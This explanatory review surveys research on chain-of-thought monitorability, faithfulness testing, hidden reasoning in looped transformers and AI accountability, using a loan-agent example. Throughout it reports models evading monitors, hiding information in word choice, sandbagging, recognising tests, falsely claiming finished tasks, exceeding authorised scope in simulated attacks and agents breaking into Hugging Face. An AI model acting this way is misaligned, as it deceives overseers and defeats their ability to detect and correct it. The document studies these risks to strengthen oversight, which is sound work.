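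In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in their earlier scoring method. An intervention with no effect will appear to have a positive one about half the time because of chance differences between samples. They now use one batch of responses to decide whether an effect is real and a separate batch to compute the score. The correction overturned an earlier finding that monitorability fell late in training on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). By then the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect.

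### How monitorable the models were

Guan and colleagues found that most of the reasoning models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and answers. Monitors that saw all of this generally did best. These results support the claim that reasoning provides evidence missing from a log of actions, at least for the kinds of behaviour tested.

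Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes get similar ability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that writes little with a smaller one that writes more. The smaller model needs more computing power to finish the job and may do it slightly less well, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

The results varied considerably between tests. Monitorability was very low in a test that used anecdotes from an internet forum to see whether models sided with the user in a personal dispute. Monitors also missed some cases in which a model claimed to have completed a task even though its tools had failed. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model may not have needed to mention it in its reasoning.

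OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made them easier to monitor, particularly when they had written little the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the reply. The questioning that Bovens considers essential to accountability may therefore work on AI models, but the questioner would also want to see the reasoning behind the reply.

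Comparisons between companies are less reliable. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 did well relative to the length of their reasoning, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, but all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may read text from their own family more easily. The study also had to leave out models whose developers share only summaries of their reasoning.

A g-mean² score depends on both the model and its monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a monitor that doesn't know French reading a faithful chain of thought in French. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), an independent study, uses the same measure with a different monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so a score of 0.7 there need not mean the same as 0.7 in OpenAI's study. Comparisons are safer within one study. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies OpenAI's public tests to a new model, Beam, and to GLM-5.3-Flash,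 a similarly sized model that exposes its full chain of thought. It finds that the two models match on the process tests.

### When harmful traces are rare

A monitor can score well on these tests even if most of its alerts are false. Suppose a company monitors one million traces, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones.

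| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

This monitor has a g-mean² of 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891, which is excellent. Yet only 90 of its 10,089 alerts are true, fewer than one in a hundred. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, the company will need about 840 hours of review to find 90 harmful traces, and will still miss ten. G-mean² does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so it is useful for comparing models but cannot show how many reviewers to hire.

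Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the false alerts to about 100, and nearly half of all alerts would then be true. Guan and colleagues expect their monitors to raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use than in the tests. They say false alarms have not been a big problem when OpenAI monitors its own coding agents, though they call this evidence anecdotal. False alarms also matter less when nobody has to read them. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the system can ask the model for another response at little expense, even a monitor with many false alarms may be worth using.

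For accountability, an alert is a reason to look at a trace, but someone still has to judge what is in it. A bank that treated every alert in the example as proof of misconduct would be wrong about more than 99% of them.

### Whether people can read it

An automated monitor may be able to follow text that a judge or a loan applicant cannot, so legibility needs its own score. Davies and Bearman propose a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) as one of several measures that developers should disclose. Researchers calibrate a language model against human ratings, and the model then grades the reasoning. It assesses whether a person with the same language abilities as the user could follow the reasoning without help, regardless of whether the reasoning is correct or faithful.

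Google DeepMind already reports legibility in roughly this way, while Anthropic and OpenAI use other definitions. Davies and Bearman cite research that found leading models already use words in ways that look unnatural to human readers. They also note that OpenAI, in a report on misbehaving agents, printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Such a translation helps readers, but a court or regulator relying on it would also have to ask who made it and whether it was accurate.

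### Testing for faithfulness

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful to the computation behind the answer, and each needs a different test.

A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. Researchers test for this by planting a cue, such as a hint, and checking whether it changes the answer. If it does but the chain of thought never mentions it, the written reasoning has left out a factor that influenced the answer.

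The model may also need the extra computation of producing more text, even though the words do not describe that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing steps. If the lending agent writes that the applicant earns £30,000 and a researcher changes this to £3,000, the decision should change. If it does not, that line probably had little effect on the decision.

A model may hide information in its exact choice or order of words, a practice called steganography. To test for this, researchers reword the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse at the task, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader would have missed.

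A common test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model reports using it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that the models did not always report using them. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, embedded hints in over 9,000 test cases and found "systematic underreporting".

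Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests using planted hints are becoming less useful. Newer models fall for the hints less often, and when a model ignores a hint, researchers can't learn whether it would have admitted to using it. Passing a test with an artificial hint is also little evidence that a model will disclose the ordinary facts that influence its decisions.

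### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations on the premise that a faithful one should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models questions on topics such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and collected each answer with the model's explanation of it. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different question, first without seeing the explanation and then with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions. Except in the moral dilemmas, the second question came from real data and differed from the first in at most two features.

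The score is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that the explanation provides. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 10 out of a possible 30 points, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Most of the tests used explanations that models give to users, but Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion with chains of thought.

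To test whether models know something special about themselves, researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, they scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but the substitutes still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Explanations may be useful for prediction largely because they give a sensible account of how anyone would answer the question.

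Some explanations made prediction worse. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die and swerving to kill four women. It let the men die, and its explanation was that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An applicant given a reason like that would be arguing against a principle that had not really decided her case.

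Randomness could be part of the problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues measured this effect for two of the models they tested. Someone who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored about 78%, while its explanations scored 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

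### The dispute over what a chain of thought is worth

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Drawing on earlier studies, they conclude that these chains are "frequently unfaithful", giving a wrong picture of how models arrive at their answers.

Emmons and colleagues offered a more hopeful explanation of the same failures in a 2025 paper on models that try to evade monitors. The failures occurred on tasks the model could do without a chain of thought, so it could work out the answer internally and write a justification afterwards. The researchers found that monitoring worked almost perfectly when the task required written reasoning.

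Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested whether that requirement is enough. In one experiment, they asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to diagnose thyroid conditions from patients' records. They selected cases in which the model needed its chain of thought, meaning that it had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without one. They then removed one detail at a time from the record and compared how often the model got the diagnosis right with and without that detail, using 1,000 chains of thought for each estimate.

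The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its chain of thought. It often restated the whole record at the beginning, so the researchers counted a detail as a reason only if the model used it in its argument.

Bürger and colleagues tested a possible defence of monitoring: that the model needed the text for something else, such as converting laboratory values, and took the patient's sex into account only at the last moment. They supplied the missing detail only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have worked through the reasoning process without appearing in what the model wrote. This could happen if a detail slightly biases many steps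 that are about other things.

Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and a patient's sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis. Their measure also does not penalise a model for falsely saying that a detail influenced it, so a model that listed every detail as influential would get a perfect score. They still expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the matter in question, which is probably the situation Emmons and colleagues tested.

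The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from the text. Barez and colleagues want an explanation of how the model reached its answer. A monitor only has to detect a particular kind of conduct, which it can often do even when the text is incomplete.

The evidence supports using chains of thought to look for misconduct that takes planning, such as an agent working out over many steps how to falsify a credit file. There is much weaker evidence that they can show an applicant whether her sex or postcode counted against her, because such details can affect a decision without the model having to reason about them. A chain of thought that does not mention her postcode should therefore not reassure her. She would learn more if the bank or a regulator changed the postcode and reran the application several times.

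It is also uncertain how many serious harms would require an AI system to reason at length. Korbak and colleagues think sabotage and similar plans probably would, but they expect that some dangerous actions will not, particularly as people trust AI systems with more important tasks.

### Why punishing bad thoughts can hide them

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding good final answers, whatever the chain of thought contains. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space in which the model can think what it likes without punishment. A developer who finds a model writing about cheating may want to penalise those passages. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing about it. If cheating still earns a reward, training may well favour the second. The monitor then detects no mention of cheating, and the developer may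 believe that the problem has gone.

Guan and colleagues trained two models under this kind of pressure to see whether their tests would detect its effects. They rewarded one model for making its chain of thought uninformative, and its monitorability fell sharply, mainly because it wrote much less. They penalised the other for mentioning three topics, and it became slightly harder to monitor in only one of the 13 evaluations. That suggests narrow pressure may do limited damage. However, the effect could also have been small because the topics seldom came up during training.

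The pressure on written reasoning can be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the chain of thought and the final answer, so rewarding answers that look good may also change the reasoning. Penalties for length encourage a model to leave steps out. Developers who show the chain of thought to users may also come under pressure to make it look safe, to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. O'Neill warns that people shade the truth when they know their words will become public, and something similar may happen in training, though there the motive is the developer's.

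So far, ordinary training seems to have done little harm to monitorability. Guan and colleagues followed two large training runs at OpenAI and found that monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, with a noticeable dip in the middle of one run. Two runs from one company are limited evidence. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing how the company trains its models. Korbak and colleagues do not think developers should rule out such pressure altogether, since supervising a model's reasoning might improve its behaviour enough to outweigh the loss of monitorability.

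Developers also test whether a model can reshape its chain of thought in response to monitoring. This was difficult for earlier models. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic measured a slight increase in this ability in Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. A model that can disguise its reasoning will not necessarily do so. A chain of thought can also become less informative without any disguise. OpenAI has reported a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

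## Reasoning that is never written down

A model that can finish a task without writing down its reasoning leaves no chain of thought to check. Every language model does some of its work this way, because it runs through many layers of computation before producing each word. How much reasoning it can do before each word depends on how capable it is and how many steps its design allows, and developers have recently been increasing both.

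### How a loop adds steps

The blog Astral Codex Ten uses a toy transformer with four layers to explain the design behind much of the current worry. In the ordinary version, the numbers go through layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and then the model writes a word. In the looped version, the process has a detour:

1. The numbers go through layers 1, 2 and 3.
2. The result returns to layer 2 instead of moving on to layer 4.
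3. Layers 2 and 3 process it a second time, and then a third.
4. The result goes to layer 4, and the model writes its word.

The path is now 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model performs eight steps of computation with four layers. Engineers call this technique recurrent depth and a model that uses it a looped transformer. The intermediate result passed around the loop is a list of thousands of numbers, which people cannot read. Some researchers call reasoning in this form "neuralese".

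Repeating a layer helps a model less than adding a new one, because a repeated layer applies the same knowledge again and doesn't give the model more room to store knowledge. Astral Codex Ten compares this to giving a mathematician more time instead of hiring a better one. Eight steps in a loop hide about as much from a person monitoring the model as eight steps in separate layers, but loops are a concern because they make extra steps easy to add.

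A looped lending agent might internally compute some of the subtotals it would otherwise have to write down. If it got one wrong, the mistake would not appear in the text.

### Measuring the room for unwritten reasoning

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written word.

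Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. They break the computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and count how many have to happen one after another. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Counting layers would be ambiguous, because engineers can disagree about what a layer is.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

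- Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps.
- Each unit in the second multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and applies the function (one step), which makes four.
- The output multiplies four numbers and adds them, which takes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3, or 9. Finding the shortest circuit for a real model is impractical, so the researchers calculate an upper limit on its depth. The limit is 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high, so making an ordinary transformer bigger adds depth slowly.

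Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token (a word or piece of a word), and S is the number of tokens in the text. The logarithms are rounded up. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 100 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 8,200. Running all its layers twice would raise that to 16,400. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

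Other designs could go much further:

| Design | How reasoning can continue without written words | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Once through the layers | Grows mainly with the number of layers |
| Looped transformer | Several times through the same layers | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Recurrent network | Through the layers and from one token to the next | Grows with the layers plus the length of the text |
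| Latent reasoning | The model's final internal state becomes its next input, in place of a word | Depth of one pass × number of unwritten steps |
| Lasting memory in unreadable form | From one task to later ones | No fixed limit |

The answer can depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, studied a model that produces a draft of its text and revises it over many steps. If people can't interpret what passes between those steps, its depth is up to 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. If they can, it is up to 23,571, or 1.1 times. (Engels and colleagues count operations differently from Sheffield and colleagues, so their totals are not directly comparable.)

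Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for deciding when written text counts as a break in the hidden computation. It counts if the model originally learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, and if nobody has since added new symbols or turned the text into a code for something else. A developer can apply the rule before training, using the model's design and training plan. But text still counts as a break after further training has made it illegible, so a model can have a low depth and a chain of thought that nobody understands. The measure also shows only how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, and a model may not use all of it.

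### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

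Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought. He said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. OpenAI has therefore given a limit on Astra's depth, but the claim about loops still rests on the anonymous source. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

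Two days after the news report, OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose chapter on monitorability includes an external evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the main finding, a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

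Astral Codex Ten gives the best case for Pachocki and for finding the factor of two reassuring. OpenAI's models had been getting deeper for years, from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and nobody treated this as a scandal. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model with 100 layers has to write down an intermediate result nine times along the way, and a model with 200 layers has to do so four times. The deeper model gives a monitor fewer chances to notice the plan, but a model that could loop 1,000 times would give it none, because it could finish the plan without writing down any intermediate results.

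The comparison with GPT-4 may understate the change. Sheffield and colleagues, whose group includes Greenblatt, found that open-source models have hardly become deeper since GPT-4. They think OpenAI's best models before Astra were plausibly about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the model it replaced. Even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth in depth. Outsiders cannot convert Pachocki's ratio into a number of layers because OpenAI has not disclosed how many GPT-4 has.

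Some critics reject this kind of calculation altogether. Hashim reports that they see any step that weakens monitoring to improve performance as irreversible, because it breaks a norm that other companies might have kept. Their objection is about precedent, so it doesn't depend on Astra's exact depth.

Depth may not be the main cause of the decline. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, though the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

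### Control over the written text

A model can also become harder to monitor by shaping what it writes. OpenAI measures one form of this, which it calls controllability. Researchers give a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters, and count how often it complies. A low score is good for monitoring, because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either.

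In March 2026, models scored low when instructed to control their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* covers 13 models and reports scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* cites a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the accompanying study, perhaps because OpenAI's range excludes older models. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time, but suggested tracking it as an early warning.

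The warning came within six months. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these scores from the Astra system card:

| Model | Share of instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These scores are comparable because they cover chains of thought of similar length. Comparing Astra's 60.9% with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking would be misleading, because OpenAI's score was for longer chains, which are harder for models to control.

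The 60.9% is not the probability that Astra will hide a plan, because following an instruction about style is easier than reasoning through a harmful plan without writing it down. OpenAI therefore also tested evasion more directly. Gizmodo quotes its finding that merely telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. According to Financial Express, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings then had only tool calls and no chain of thought. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitor in a separate test, its monitorability fell further.

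OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. However, the company saw no evidence of steganography, and evasion seemed largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Most of the findings also come from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not establish that it tends to do so by itself.

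OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings. A company might reasonably prefer a better-behaved model that is harder to read, but it needs evidence that the model does behave better, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during that test. OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the limits of OpenAI's monitoring.

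The chain of thought is still useful. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra completed a simulated attack on software outside its authorised scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often acknowledged the scope of its task in its reasoning before going beyond it. Anyone investigating such an attack would learn from the text that the agent had recognised the limit.

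The trend has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. Thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape, but he expects monitoring the reasoning alone to have little value soon.

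### Why written reasoning is losing ground

OpenAI has since looked for the causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote and the company published on 10 November, does not measure monitorability directly. It uses two proxies: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and how well it can control its chain of thought when it has one. The researchers considered four influences:

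- **Pretraining**, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better prediction improves reasoning without a chain of thought.
- **Architecture**, the model's design. Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which developers reward good answers. It can increase control over the chain of thought.
- **Model-generated data**, meaning training text written by other models. It can also increase control.

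OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The finding about pretraining is probably the most troubling, because developers can choose not to use loops but can hardly give up on better prediction, which is a basic aim of building language models.

Developers measure how well a model predicts text with perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without written reasoning. This correlation may have other causes, since newer models also differ from older ones in other ways, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result.

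OpenAI has also published a graph of its models' perplexity over time. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, but improved hugely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If the graph is right, this source of unwritten reasoning hardly grew while researchers were coming to rely on chains of thought, and it is now growing quickly. However, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on only a small amount of text.

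OpenAI has reported mixed results for reinforcement learning. In March, it reported that a small open model's controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. Both may be true, since the effect could depend on the model and on what the training rewards. A regulator should therefore not assume that such training is safe or harmful for monitoring without measuring its effect in the model concerned.

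OpenAI calls its proxies imperfect. According to Inc. Russia, the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., one reason is that in some of the tests, models with greater control over their chains of thought were no better at evading monitors. A model that can work without writing may also keep writing out of habit. Still, self-interest is unlikely to explain the conclusion, which is awkward for a company that relies on chain-of-thought monitoring in its own safety cases.

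### Turning the numbers into words

If a model reasons without writing its reasoning down, investigators can try to read the computation itself by examining the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it works. Interpretability researchers have many ways to search activations for a particular concept, but an investigator may not know in advance which concept to look for.

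Anthropic's natural language autoencoders address this by describing activations in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method translates in both directions:

1. The researchers take a set of activations from the model under study.
2. One model turns these numbers into a written description.
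3. Another model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

The second model checks the description by trying to recover the original numbers from it. If the description omits something important, the recovered numbers should be less accurate. This check doesn't require anyone to supply the meanings of the activations, which are unknown.

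Anthropic used the method to look for signs that a model thinks it is being tested but doesn't write this down. A developer who only searches the chain of thought for remarks about being tested could underestimate how often the model suspects a test. This matters for Astra because good results in safety tests are less reassuring if the model recognised the tests.

A measured rate of test awareness is hard to interpret without knowing how often the readings are wrong. Suppose the readings indicate test awareness in 6% of all cases, including 4% of the cases where the model has none. Even if they missed no real cases, the true rate would be only about 2%. A comparison between similar evaluations would be more reliable than a single rate, provided the error was about the same in each.

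A deeper problem with the method is that training favours text from which a model can reconstruct the activations, which is not necessarily text from which a person would learn the truth. The two models could come to use particular words or phrasings as a private code, so text that looks exactly like an explanation may be closer to compressed data. Because of this risk, Sheffield and colleagues exclude text from their definition of an interpretable step if developers have strongly optimised it to encode activations.

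### Could such a reading serve as evidence?

Suppose the applicant's lawyer obtains a reading of the lending agent's activations that includes the sentence "The postcode suggests a high-risk area." The bank replies that the agent never considered the postcode. A court would need answers to several questions before relying on the reading.

Anyone relying on a method for reading a model's unwritten reasoning would first need to know whether it works on cases with known answers. Researchers could give a model a fact, make sure the model doesn't mention it in its output, and check whether the method detects it. They would also need to test cases without the fact, to see how often the method reports it anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar standard, under which any part of a computation is interpretable if people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that part alone,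 even when others look for questions they can't answer. A method that works on one model might not work on its successor.

US federal courts have a related standard for scientific testimony. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have considered whether a method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known error rate, and how widely specialists accept it. Wide acceptance would be hard to show for a technique introduced in May 2026. Its error rate would also have to be established for the kind of question before the court, because an error rate for test awareness would be of little use in a case about postcodes.

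Even an accurate reading of the agent's activations may not show whether the postcode affected the decision. The postcode was in the application, so the activations would probably represent it either way. To find out, an expert would have to change that part of the activations and see whether the refusal became an approval. An opposing expert should then be able to repeat the experiment.

Commercial models cause the most trouble with this repetition because it requires access to the weights, which the developer of a closed model keeps to itself. Researchers can check a method on open models, but this doesn't validate its use on Astra or Claude. If the developer is the defendant and only it can produce a reading, the court has little more than the company's own account. OpenAI has begun to give some outsiders access. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed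 agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, including the interpretability company Goodfire, which will analyse model internals mainly to monitor and debug training runs. These agreements would not give the applicant's expert access to the agent that refused her.

Preserving the evidence is easier. If the bank keeps every word the agent read and wrote, and the developer keeps the same version of the model, an expert can run the text through that model again and recreate the activations almost exactly. Nobody then has to save the activations, which would take up an enormous amount of space. A summary of the chain of thought would not be enough, and neither would a newer version of the model.

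For now, such readings are better suited to finding leads than to proving a case. A reading about postcodes would give a regulator a reason to rerun applications with the postcodes changed. The bank could not dismiss the result of that test by attacking the interpretability method. Such tests work less well for a one-off action such as a break-in, because investigators may not be able to recreate the circumstances closely enough.

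### What the hidden steps buy

Developers have good commercial reasons to let models reason without writing their steps down. A looped model can get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper network. Writing also limits how much information a model can carry from one step to the next, because it has to compress a rich internal state into one word and then build a new state from that word. If models can produce better medical or scientific answers with the same computing power by skipping this step, requiring readable text is worse for patients as well as shareholders.

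The savings have limits. Each loop uses computing power that could have gone into more written reasoning, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that OpenAI probably chose a modest number of loops as the best balance between the two. It adds that today's models learned to reason partly from people's written reasoning, and that developers do not yet know how to train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem. Economics and technical limits therefore provide some of the current restraint on unwritten reasoning. A better training method could remove that restraint even if no company decided to give up monitoring.

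The loss of inspectability mostly harms people other than the developer, who gets a cheaper model. An applicant, or a company whose servers an agent attacks, loses evidence about what went wrong. This mismatch is the strongest reason to doubt that developers will find the right balance by themselves. A single company that gave up loops would also bear the whole cost while its competitors kept using them. In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that he believed broader interventions were required.

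Some of the loss may be recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for helping to predict the model's answer. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose chains of thought had been deliberately made worse. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. But text that predicts an answer well may still misdescribe how the model reached it, and success with test models doesn't establish that the method would work for a model as capable as Astra.

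Sheffield and colleagues propose an easier step, in which developers report the opaque serial depth of their models. Companies that keep their designs secret could express it as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's "factor of two" was a similar comparison, but between two secret designs.

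## Records of what AI systems say to one another

Although a model can reason without writing anything down, two agents have to communicate to work together, and whoever runs the channel can keep a copy of what they send. Investigators got much of their evidence from such copies after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The copies were enough to answer many of their questions but had gaps, some of which better record-keeping could have prevented.

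### What passes between agents

In the loan case, the lending agent delegates part of its work when it asks the credit agency's agent for a score. If the applicant had her own agent, it might negotiate the interest rate with the bank's agent, each making offers within its owner's limits. Agents also exchange results, and an agent that receives a result usually hasn't seen the work behind it.

The text of a message is often not enough to explain what went wrong. An agent may have made an offer that its owner never authorised, for example, or the investigator may not know which of many identical copies sent a reply. A useful record would hold the following:

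| Item | In the loan case | What an investigator can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agency's agent, its version and the particular run | Tell which copy sent the reply |
| For whom | The credit agency | Find the firm that has to correct the file |
| With what authority | The applicant's consent to a credit check; the bank's limits on what its agent may decide alone | Tell an agent that overstepped from one that followed a bad instruction |
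| The words exchanged | The full query and reply, with times | Notice that a doubt about the applicant's name dropped out along the way |
| The reasoning before each message | The raw chain of thought, tied to the message that followed it | Learn what the agent made of the two missed payments |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions for investigators of a serious incident from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The questions include which models took part, how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether different copies of a model colluded. Investigators can only answer the question about collusion if they have records from several agents that can be matched by time.

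Agents should be easier to document than people because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. But Cranefield and Oren note that an agent needs to consider what information to preserve if it may later have to give an account. In practice, its operator will make most of that decision and may prefer not to keep evidence against itself.

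### Finding out whose agent it is

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. An agent identifier tells the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. An activity log stores the agent's inputs and outputs for later study. Real-time monitoring means analysing the activity as it happens. Chan and colleagues wanted more research on all three before anyone adopted them, because the more informative versions are also more intrusive.

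No single party sees everything. The deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while the provider of an outside service sees only the requests that reach it. The credit agency's log would therefore contain the bank's query but not the refusal. Agents can also start other agents, for instance by calling copies of themselves. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent had done this. A log that covers only the first agent may miss important work done by the others.

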